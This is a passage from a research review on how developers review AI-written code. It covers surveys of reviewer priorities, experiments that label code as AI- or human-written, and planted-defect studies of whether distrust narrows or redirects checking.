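| Running the code or exploring its behaviour | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

For AI pull requests, respondents moved running the code up from seventh place to fifth and design down from fifth to sixth. They also ranked checking tests higher, and reading the description and writing feedback lower. Because the number of strategies stayed steady, this suggests that distrust shifts checking towards whether the code works rather than broadening it. Rahman and colleagues warn that if these priorities hold in practice, reviewers could verify the change under review but pay less attention to design and teach their colleagues less.

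Ranks don't show how many minutes an activity takes. The eight ranks always add up to 36, so when one activity moves up, at least one other must move down. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on design in both cases, but an extra twenty running the code only when AI wrote it, will rank design lower for AI code. This would be the harmless kind of narrowing, in which no check is weakened.

Some of the answers are evidence against any narrowing. Respondents gave reasoning about logic the same average rank for human and AI code, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would trace logic in AI code at the expense of design. They also gave more priority to the surrounding code when reviewing AI code, and that is where a reviewer would find an existing function that the AI has duplicated. The technical problems they said would make them stop and ask for more information, including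 unexplained effects on the system's architecture, were chosen at similar rates for both kinds of code. Missing or weak tests, for example, would stop 48% of respondents with human code and 47% with AI code.

Those stopping points differed most on responsibility. Unclear ownership would make 29% of respondents pause over an AI pull request, compared with 15% for a human one. Naming a maintainer was no more popular for AI code than for human code, but 34% wanted a statement that someone could explain and maintain an AI change, compared with 16% for a human one. Asking for that statement may get a reviewer better answers about every kind of defect, although it doesn't target any particular kind.

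### Eight reasons why approval is harder

Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes an AI pull request harder to approve. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 described approval as harder. The researchers sorted their reasons into eight themes, and one answer could fall under several.

| Reason | Share of the 158 | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing project context | 40.5% | The AI does not know the rest of the system or its unwritten rules |
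| Unclear intent | 29.7% | The reviewer has to work out why the change exists |
| No accountable author | 29.7% | Nobody can explain or defend the code |
| Plausible but wrong code | 29.1% | Clean-looking code hides errors of logic or missed cases |
| Complexity and duplication | 27.2% | The AI over-engineers or repeats existing functions |
| Size and volume | 26.6% | Large changes bury the important part |
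| Weak or misleading evidence | 15.8% | Tests and explanations are shallow or overconfident |
| Security, safety and compliance | 9.5% | The code may expose passwords or sensitive data |

These reviewers expected poor design as well as errors of logic. Almost as many mentioned complexity and duplication as mentioned plausible but wrong code, and missing context can lead to either. If they neglect design when they review AI-written code, it may be because they find faults in behaviour more urgent, or easier to demonstrate by running the code, and probably not because they think AI designs well.

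Few respondents mentioned security, which is consistent with how rarely reviewers raise it in real pull requests. But respondents were asked what makes AI code harder to approve, so someone who worries equally about security in human code had no reason to mention it. The question also presupposed that AI code is harder to approve, and the percentages show only what came to mind. Measurements of the code are needed to establish whether AI-written code contains more of these faults.

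### Reviewers who say they focus more on design

Newman and colleagues report a shift that seems to suggest the opposite. After their interviews, they surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the same company. They received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, from about 9% of those invited. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

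Of the 322 respondents asked how their reviewing had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. In answer to another question, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem. Rahman and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, gave design and reading the description a lower priority for AI code.

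The two surveys compared different things. Newman and colleagues asked about all reviewing now and before AI-assisted coding, while Rahman and colleagues asked about reviewing AI-written and human-written code today. A developer could pay more attention to design than in the past and still give it a lower priority in AI-written changes than in a colleague's. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written descriptions may also spend less effort reading them and more effort checking whether the change is needed.

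The form of the question may also have influenced the answers. People tend to agree with statements put to them, particularly flattering ones, and "higher-level concerns" suggests more senior work. Rahman and colleagues avoided agree-or-disagree statements for this reason.

Reviewers at the company may also have narrowed their own checking because they trusted AI to review the rest. Some 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and interviewees said it caught small faults and left them free to consider larger questions. But just over half of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

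Workload can also make reviewers selective, even if they don't distrust the code. Among respondents who were asked how they managed their attention, 57% had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request. Reviewers reported larger changes and more pressure to work quickly than before AI-assisted coding. About 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time, and 47% said this happened more often than before, while 19% said it happened less often. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code may therefore intend to check all of it but not do so.

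Two interviewees described looking for different faults depending on who wrote the code. One said that with human-written code they check every condition to make sure the logic is right. Another said that when AI has written the whole change, they also ask whether the change should be made at all. Knowing that AI had written the code drew these two interviewees' attention to its purpose, which is not what the theory of narrowing would suggest. Others found labels for AI-written code unhelpful, or said it was hard to decide how much of a change counted as AI-written.

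The interviews also show why experts might complain more about AI without being more prejudiced against it. Most of the 24 interviewees were among the busiest reviewers in two large code repositories, with a median of 14 years' experience. They said that the same mistakes kept returning and that code authors often handled review comments badly. In the random sample, however, more people said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers may see these problems more often, and that one of the two repositories contained a lot of old code, which AI handles less well.

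## Experiments that label code as written by AI

Developers who say they distrust AI pull requests may have seen worse code in them, so their answers reflect both their opinion of AI and their judgement of its code. Experimenters can separate the two by giving reviewers identical code and changing only who they think wrote it.

### What a label isolates

Suppose 200 reviewers read the same function, each randomly shown a label saying that either an AI or a human wrote it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in skill and in their opinions of AI. If reviewers who see the AI label reject the function much more often, the label is the only plausible reason.

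Some experimenters use a crossover design, in which each reviewer sees some code with the label and some without, while other reviewers see the same pieces with the labels switched. This allows a comparison within each reviewer, which helps because people differ greatly in how fast they read. But a reviewer who sees both labeled and unlabeled code may guess what the experiment is about.

The average effect of an AI label can hide opposite reactions. If half of the reviewers become stricter with code labelled as AI-written and half become more lenient, the overall acceptance rate may not change. To learn how distrustful experts react, a researcher has to measure reviewers' trust in AI and their skill, then analyse the distrustful experts separately.

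Relabelling human code as AI-written also leaves out any mistakes distinctive to AI. A reviewer who has learned that agents sometimes call functions that don't exist may check for this, but the check will find nothing in human code, even if it is useful at work. These experiments can therefore show how a belief about the author changes reviewing, but not whether the change is appropriate for code that AI writes.

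### Early experiments with machine labels

Two experiments from 2020 used this method before AI coding assistants were common. The "machine" in both was an automated program repair tool, which generates fixes for existing bugs, so the results reflect students' views of a much weaker technology.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, asked 37 computer science students to review code in a brain scanner. Each student saw 60 short changes that people had written for open-source projects. For each change, the screen showed the supposed author for five seconds, who was a man, a woman, or a machine represented by a computer avatar. The student then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. About half of the students saw a given change with one author, and the rest saw it with a different author.

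The students accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. These numbers only weakly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that reviewers are biased against machines. Most of the gap is between the changes labelled as a woman's and the rest. With about 570 decisions per label, the 1.7-point difference between the machine and male labels could easily be due to chance. The students also spent the same average time, 21.7 seconds, on changes with either of those two labels, although the 25-second limit left them little time to check any change more carefully.

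Their stated opinions were more lopsided. When the researchers asked them to compare the two kinds of change, they described the machine's work as worse in 23 remarks and as better in 8. Yet only four students said they would consider whether a human or a machine had written a change.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students each reviewed six bug fixes to a Java charting library. They had up to ten minutes per fix and access to the whole codebase, including its tests. The researchers randomly credited three of the fixes to a repair tool and three to a human programmer. The label made no detectable difference to how often the students accepted a fix (60% when credited to the machine, 52% when credited to the human), how often they were right (65% and 60%) or how long they took (just under six minutes for both). But they looked more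 at the tests when they thought a machine had written the fix, and more at the code itself when they thought a person had.

This may be an example of selective scrutiny, with the students spending the same total effort but directing more of it to the tests. The result agrees with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, whose respondents said they ran or inspected tests more often for AI code. But the study had only ten students, and they weren't simply distrustful. They rated the machine's fixes as less readable but better overall, and they were more willing to give the machine a critical task. Bertram and colleagues suggest that the students may have turned to the tests because they found the machine's code harder to read or wanted to confirm that it worked.

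Neither experiment was designed to study experts. Bertram and colleagues cite research by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while expert programmers were less accepting of the automated repairs. If that holds for today's AI, experiments with students may understate how strongly experienced reviewers react to an AI label.

### Telling people that Copilot wrote the code

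Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, used code that an AI had written and varied only whether they told participants so. They had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, write parts of three small Java projects, using prompts chosen to cause mistakes. They gave 28 people from a university, mostly students, 20 minutes per project to find and repair the 12 bugs. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised this.

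The table gives some of the results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| Measure | Informed | Not informed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Time with eyes resting on the screen, per project | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
| Use of search and code-tracing features, per project | 4.6 times | 2.8 times | 0.078 |
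| Use of Copilot, per project | 11.2 times | 6.1 times | 0.093 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The informed participants searched more, felt they worked harder and repaired more bugs. The evidence for several of these differences is weak on its own. Tang and colleagues compared the groups on more than twenty measures, and chance alone would produce p-values below 0.10 on two or three of them. About ten had p-values that low, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although several of the measures overlap.

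Knowing that AI wrote the code seems to have helped with most of the bugs. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve, equally well on three and worse on one. The bugs included missing cases, wrong default values and a constructor that gave a lion feathers, so the benefit wasn't limited to one kind of mistake. But all twelve were functional defects. Some participants complained that Copilot's code was repetitive, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone removed the repetition, so the experiment can't show whether closer attention to bugs made the code less maintainable.

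In interviews, participants expected Copilot to get the syntax right and the logic wrong. One said they would trust it with repetitive code but double-check the logic. This deliberate selective scrutiny may be a sensible way to divide limited time, but it fails when the error is in the repetitive code, for example if Copilot has copied one wrong value into every button of a calculator.

The experiment also gave suspicious participants an advantage. Every piece of code that participants had to repair contained a bug, so nobody could raise a false alarm by rejecting sound code. The informed group used Copilot more, so some of their extra repairs may have come from the assistant instead of from closer checking. Repairing code also differs from reviewing it, because someone repairing code gets feedback each time they run it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without ever learning that it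 fails.

### Longer looking at labelled code

Khojah and colleagues tested the label in a setting closer to ordinary code review. Their 32 practitioners came from 20 organisations and averaged seven years in the software industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written all the code.

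They then planted faults in the files, such as wrong conditions and wrong starting values, along with quality problems such as duplicated code and unexplained numbers. They chose seven segments of 2 to 25 lines to compare. In two of each participant's four files, the segment had a highlighted header attributing it to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, with the time and the prompt. For each segment, half of the participants saw the header and half did not. They also rotated the order of the files so that tiredness or practice would not distort the comparison.

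An eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one point for at least a fifth of a second, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Total fixation time measures how long someone looks at a segment. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading.

Participants looked longer at segments with the header. In the researchers' statistical model, fixation time increased by about 40%, with a plausible range from about 9% to 75%, before allowing for differences between segments. Average fixation time rose from about 15 seconds to 20 for a six-line segment with nested conditions, and by 15 seconds, or 60%, for the most complicated segment, which was 25 lines long. It hardly changed for segments that took little time to read.

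The jumps stayed about the same length. The model's estimate of the header's effect is about 1%, with a plausible range from 7% shorter to 11% longer. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only read it for longer.

Distrust is one explanation for the extra time. One game developer said that odd, complicated code from a human suggests there was a reason for it, while the same code from an AI just looks strange. A reviewer who thinks this way may well object to AI code on weaker evidence. The objection would help if the complexity is needless, but would be a false alarm if the complexity handles a rare case.

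However, the header also was highlighted and included a prompt that participants could compare with the code, and the unlabelled code had no equivalent. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, some by going back and forth between it and the code to check whether the tool had done as asked. The highlighting alone can't explain the result, since very short segments with a header got little extra attention. The prompt might, because comparing it with complicated code takes longer than comparing it with two simple lines. A better control would be a header that named a human author and quoted the task that person had received. If reviewers looked just as long at code with that header, the extra time would have little to do with AI.

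### Whether saccade length measures thoroughness

Researchers disagree about what short saccades (jumps of the eye) mean. Bertram and colleagues expected distrustful readers to make shorter saccades because they would search more randomly and less efficiently, while Khojah and colleagues would have taken short saccades as a sign of careful reading. Under either interpretation, a label that caused distrust should have shortened the saccades, but the labels did not shorten them in either experiment. The average was about 100 pixels in both.

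Even if short jumps do reflect careful reading, their average length doesn't measure how much a reviewer rereads. If one reviewer reads a 25-line function once and another reads it three times at the same pace, their jumps are equally long on average. But the second has three times the fixation time, and most people would call that reviewer more thorough. Participants who spent longer on labelled code without changing the length of their jumps must have made more fixations or longer ones, and both are compatible with rereading. Khojah and colleagues' conclusion that thoroughness was the same therefore depends heavily on one proxy.

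Saccade length is an even poorer measure of breadth. A broad review covers every part of the change, the tests, the functions that call the new code and any existing code that does the same job. The average jump within a segment doesn't show whether the reviewer looked at any of these. The participants couldn't have looked at most of them because, to keep the task simple, the researchers had removed dependencies on other files and supplied no tests. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they give more priority to tests, surrounding code and running the program when AI has written a change, but participants in this experiment had little opportunity to do so.

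Bertram and colleagues had a better design for testing the narrowing claim, although their sample was tiny. Their students could open the tests and the rest of the codebase, and the share of attention they gave to each changed. Repeating that experiment with experienced developers and current AI labels would test the claim more directly than measuring saccades.

### Different expectations, different checks

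Khojah and colleagues' interviews give more direct evidence of what reviewers were looking for. Twenty participants reported no change in their criteria, and one of them, an engineer with 12 years' experience, said that it was all code and needed careful review anyway. Twelve others did change their criteria, and the direction of the change depended on how much they trusted AI.

Participants with lower trust expected AI to misunderstand its instructions and produce code that looked right but did the wrong thing, so they focused on logic. A developer with two years' experience said that tests and automated style checkers usually catch a human's mistakes, but that AI-written code might pass them and still be logically wrong. Participants with higher trust expected sound logic but poor quality, so they focused on readability, conventions and consistency with the rest of the code. A test manager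 with six years' experience trusted AI's logic more than a human's but thought AI caused more quality problems.

The narrowing hypothesis predicts this for the low-trust reviewers, but the high-trust reviewers were also selective, in the opposite direction. Reviewers seem to focus on where they believe AI goes wrong, and distrust matters mainly because it often comes with the belief that AI gets the logic wrong. A developer who distrusts AI because of its clumsy designs should then look hard at design. The surveys only partly support this explanation. Many of Rahman and colleagues' respondents complained of needless complexity and duplication in AI code, but still gave design a lower priority when reviewing it.

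The interviews are limited evidence because participants explained their reviews afterwards, when they knew that AI labels were involved, and people often describe their own attention badly. Eye movements showed no consistent difference between the twelve and the other participants. Most of the 32 expressed some mistrust of AI, including many who said they hadn't changed their criteria, so distrust doesn't automatically lead to different checks. The researchers report no comparison between junior and senior participants, and the individual cases show no clear pattern by seniority.

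The largest gap is that Khojah and colleagues never measured which planted faults the participants found. Their files contained both logic faults and quality problems, and the participants wrote comments and chose whether to approve each file. Matching the comments with the planted faults would have shown whether low-trust reviewers found more of the logic faults and overlooked the duplicated code. The researchers considered performance outside the study's scope and told the participants they wouldn't assess it, so the participants may have searched less hard. More importantly, the experiment can't show whether differences in attention or criteria affected which defects reviewers caught or missed.

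### Labels, complexity and wrong decisions

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did score decisions. The researchers asked 385 people to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision. On sites such as GitHub, this kind of revision offers replacement code in response to a reviewer's comment, and others can accept or reject it with a click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label credited the revision to a human or an AI, and each participant saw only one combination. They also controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

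Complex code led participants to accept wrong revisions more often, increasing over-reliance. The label had no statistically supported effect on the outcomes, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

If an AI label made reviewers more ready to object, they should have rejected more revisions, both correct and wrong. The experiment provides no evidence of such a shift. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, by contrast, more than twice as many respondents said they would block an AI pull request as said they would block a human one when they were still unsure about part of it.

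The difference in tasks may explain some of the contrast. Survey respondents complained about AI pull requests that were large, had no clear purpose and had no author who could explain them. Few of these worries apply to a proposed revision labeled as AI-written, because it is small and somebody has just asked for it. People may also overstate their strictness when they answer a questionnaire about an imagined case.

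The lack of a statistically supported effect also doesn't rule out a modest one. With roughly 190 people seeing each label, chance could produce a gap of up to about ten percentage points in their acceptance rates. If only half of them saw a wrong revision, the gap in wrong acceptances could reach about 14 points by chance. Huang and colleagues' students were four points less likely to accept a machine's changes than those of men and women combined. Singh and colleagues' experiment could have missed an effect that small. Its result does make it unlikely that the label has a large average effect on this kind of decision.

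We learn less about distrustful experts from this experiment because it varied labels, not trust. Reviewers who distrust AI could react strongly to the label while others react the opposite way. The overall count of right and wrong decisions also doesn't show which kinds of defect people noticed.

In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, reviewers gave labelled code the most extra time when it was complicated. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complicated, and there was no clear sign that an AI label reduced these errors. The participants and tasks differed, so the findings can't be directly combined, but they suggest that a team shouldn't count on wariness to make up for code that is hard to understand.

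Complexity may have lowered reviewers' sensitivity or made their criterion more lenient. Singh and colleagues had proposed something like the second explanation, that people under heavier mental load would rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion was at hand. Decisions about correct revisions would help distinguish the two, since reviewers with lower sensitivity would reject more of them and more lenient reviewers would accept more.

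### Rating the code and rating its author

Reviewers may also distrust the person who used the AI, even if they think no worse of the code. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, describes a preregistered experiment that measured opinions of both. Researchers at a large technology company showed 1,026 participants the same Python code and told them that a fellow engineer had written it with or without AI assistance. They also varied whether the engineer was a man or a woman.

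The code's average quality rating was 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The engineer's average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. The sample was large enough that, given the reported statistics, any true drop in the code's rating was probably no more than about a third of a point, or roughly half the drop in the engineer's rating.

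The drop was twice as large for women who had used AI (0.83 points) as for men (0.41). It came almost entirely from participants who didn't use the company's AI assistant themselves. They rated engineers who had used AI 0.90 points lower, while participants who used the assistant showed no significant change. The average therefore hides a difference in how the two groups reacted to the label. Participants who didn't use the assistant didn't necessarily distrust its output, and the report doesn't indicate whether they were more skilled.

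Participants gave opinions of a short piece of code and didn't have to find faults in it or decide whether to merge it, but distinguishing opinions of the code from opinions of its author still helps to interpret the surveys. When reviewers say they trust an AI pull request less, they may partly mean that they doubt whether the submitter understands it. That doubt could lead them to ask for an explanation or a second opinion without making them more likely to find fault with the code. The doubt would be reasonable in a project where the submitter will have to maintain the change.

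This experiment described the code as written by a human with help from AI, so there was always a person responsible for it. A pull request from a coding agent may have no such person, which leaves the reviewer to direct any doubt at the code itself or at the company behind the agent. It is an open question whether ratings of the code would stay the same in that case.

### How reviewers can look longer and decide the same

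Rahman and colleagues call the evidence on provenance labels mixed, and say it depends on the task and on what the researchers measured. However, a label can make people look longer without changing their decisions, and the evidence for each result comes mostly from different experiments. Khojah and colleagues measured how long people looked at the code but did not compare their accuracy, while Singh and colleagues scored decisions on a different task.

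The extra time may have been too short to matter. Fifteen more seconds on the hardest segment is a large proportional increase, but a reviewer who hasn't understood a function after 25 seconds may need several more minutes or a test run.

It also matters whether the extra time brings in new information. Suppose a reviewer approves a change once they are 95% sure that it is sound. Sound code passes each of their checks 90% of the time and defective code passes 60% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the code is sound by 1.5. If the reviewer starts out 90% sure of a colleague's code, the odds are 9 to 1, and it takes two passes to get above 95%. If the same reviewer is only 80% sure of AI-written code, the odds are 4 to 1, and it takes four passes, so lower trust makes the review longer but leaves the reviewer no more certain at the end.

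If the four checks are independent and the reviewer rejects any change that fails one, the longer review changes decisions. The share of defective code that passes falls from 36% to 13%, and the share of sound code that passes falls from 81% to 66%. But if the third and fourth checks only repeat the first two, because the reviewer is rereading the same lines with the same question in mind, code that passed the first two will pass again. The reviewer then spends twice as long and feels more confident, but accepts the same changes.

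Tang and colleagues' informed participants seem to have gathered new information, since they searched and traced the code more and repaired more bugs. Khojah and colleagues' participants couldn't run tests or follow the code into other files, so they may have spent some of their extra time rereading. This interpretation is speculative, but researchers could test it by recording which lines people return to and what they do in between.

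Average decisions can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. If an AI label led reviewers to catch more logic errors but miss just as many additional design errors, an experimenter who recorded only acceptances and rejections would conclude that the label made no difference.

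## Experiments with planted defects

Experimenters can plant known defects of different kinds and record who finds which, to see whether reviewers are missing fewer defects of one kind but more of another. Few researchers have done this with AI-written code. The closest tests of the narrowing claim are experiments that steered reviewers' attention while they read ordinary code.

### A comment about one kind of bug

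Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether one reviewer's comment affects which bugs the next reviewer finds. Each of 85 developers, 73% of whom had at least three years' professional experience, reviewed one of two Java changes online. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers recorded who found the other similar bug and who found the third bug.

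The planted bugs were either null bugs, which crash the program when it tries to use a missing value, or corner-case bugs, which return a wrong answer for an unusual input. In one change, the comment was about a kind of null bug that developers rarely check for, because they expect other code to supply a proper value. In the other, it was about a corner-case bug, which developers usually look for anyway.

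| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null bug | Another null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null bug | Corner-case bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner-case bug | Another corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner-case bug | Null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

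The comment about a null bug made reviewers far more likely to find the other null bug, but the comment about a corner-case bug made no clear difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and do not distract them from other bugs.

The evidence against distraction is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In both changes, reviewers who saw a comment did worse on the kind of bug it didn't mention, by 16 and 5 percentage points. Groups of about 20 people could easily differ that much by chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a serious drop in their performance. A rough calculation combining the two changes gives a range for the true effect from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 9.

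Several reviewers who had seen no comment and missed the null bug said they had been concentrating on the logic. Nothing in the experiment suggested that AI had written the code, so a narrow focus on logic may be common in code review, whether or not the reviewer distrusts the code. If so, a developer who expects AI to get the logic wrong may only be checking what they would have checked anyway.

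The researchers had told everybody to ignore maintainability, so this experiment can't show whether a search for bugs makes people overlook poor design. They describe an earlier experiment of theirs that comes closer to testing this. Developers who read the tests before the main code found as many defects in the main code as other reviewers, and more in the tests, but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, developers similarly gave tests a higher priority and design a lower one when AI had written the change. The test-first result is the most direct sign that such a shift leads reviewers to miss more maintainability problems, although the experimenters imposed the reading order and distrust played no part.

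### A request to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, directed reviewers' attention more openly. They asked 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years' professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users of a web service. The code had two security defects. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file after a database error, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no special instructions, a request to look for security problems, or that request plus one of two checklists.

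| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The simple request raised the share of defects that people found from 12% to 54%, about a 4.5-fold increase. Braz and colleagues say it made detection eight times as likely, but that figure compares odds. Neither checklist made a detectable difference beyond the effect of the request.

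Because the assignment was random, the groups should have had similar knowledge of security. Many reviewers without the request must therefore have missed defects they could recognise. Nine of them said they missed the logged password because they were not focusing on security. One was concentrating on structure, readability and architecture. The only reviewer without the request who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

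Even with the request, about half of the reviewers missed the logged password and more than a third missed the use of MD5. Those who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge, which telling them to concentrate can't fix.

The experiment does not show whether looking for security problems had any downside, because the researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code and do not report false alarms. It does suggest that what a reviewer suspects matters a great deal. A developer who worries that AI writes insecure code might behave as if asked to look for security problems. But fewer than a tenth of Rahman and colleagues' respondents who found AI pull requests harder to approve gave security as a reason, so most distrustful reviewers may not get this benefit.

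### Starting from an AI-written review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* steered reviewers' attention with a list of problems instead of a general request. The researchers recruited 29 developers with professional experience, who had been programming for 11 years on average, and analysed 72 of their reviews of small Java and Python programs. Each program contained one to seven planted problems, mostly maintainability defects. The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, which is now very outdated. They started the rest from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers falsely presented as AI's work.

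| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Review time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's list reported more problems, but mostly minor ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the other problems that people found from scratch, and 1.6 for the other problems on ChatGPT's list. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

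Reviewers seem to have searched less widely when they had ChatGPT's list. The list contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers ended up reporting about 50%. If they had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, as they did when working from scratch, they would have reported about 70%. Part of the shortfall may be because the problems ChatGPT missed were harder for people too.

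The complete list had no such obvious effect. Reviewers who received it kept the four planted problems in a typical program and added five or six others. Reviewers working from scratch found about two of the planted problems and five or six others. A list of problems doesn't necessarily stop people from looking further, although these are rough averages and the extra problems were less serious.

Individual reviews covered about as many lines whether or not the reviewer started from a list. But reviewers who shared a list tended to comment on the same lines, which matters when a team relies on a second reader. If each reviewer misses 31% of design errors, two who miss errors independently will together miss about 10%, while two who miss the same errors will still miss 31%. If distrustful developers all expect AI to fail in the same way, adding another distrustful reviewer may catch few additional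 errors.

This experiment examined AI's comments rather than AI-written code, and its participants showed little distrust, keeping an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. The researchers call for replications because their sample was small, but a search for replications from 2025 or 2026 found none.

### A coding agent whose mistakes pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, asked the agent to write one function for each of six short Python tasks, such as combining overlapping class times or adding up members' charges. By design, the agent's first version was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the automated checks in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the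 agent. They had to get the checks to pass before submitting the code, but they knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but give no rate. They also don't report how often people objected to correct code, so their results don't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

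Success depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function in which the agent had written `<=` instead of `<`, causing it to merge back-to-back classes.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.1 on the timetable task, which almost everyone failed. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on the task they got right.

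Each participant did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but those checks led them to recognise the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. One participant had begun to suspect a trap after failing a task. Suspicion may have made people's checks better targeted rather than narrower, although they had also had more practice by then.

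Suspicion caused by a single visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is suggestive. This brief suspicion may also work differently from the lasting distrust that many developers report in surveys.

### Where the checking broke down

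Dissanayake and colleagues then traced what participants did in each task with a silent defect, using their messages to the agent, the examples they ran and their edits.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automated checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
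| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily reveal that the function ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it would not show whether the function handled refunds. A charge followed by an equal refund should total zero, so testing that case would expose the defect if the participant noticed the wrong total.

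The narrowing theory predicts that people will pursue one plausible risk and miss another. This happened in 5 of the 43 failures. In 29 failures, about two-thirds, participants never tested any particular requirement, which looks more like over-reliance or not knowing what to test.

This count may understate narrowing. The researchers could see what people typed and ran, but not which faults they had in mind while reading. Someone who mentally checked all the arithmetic and then reran the supplied example would be counted as a generic checker. Each task also contained only one silent defect, always a functional one, so nobody could catch one kind of defect at the expense of another.

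### Does skill help?

Programming skill helped in this experiment. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for those who chose intermediate and 57% for those who chose advanced. The evidence for this trend is modest (p = 0.041), and only six participants were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so those most likely to miss a defect had little sense that they needed help.

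Other experiments found little benefit from experience. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged a series of AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Half of the assertions in the test set were correct and half were wrong, so the researchers could count both misses and false alarms.

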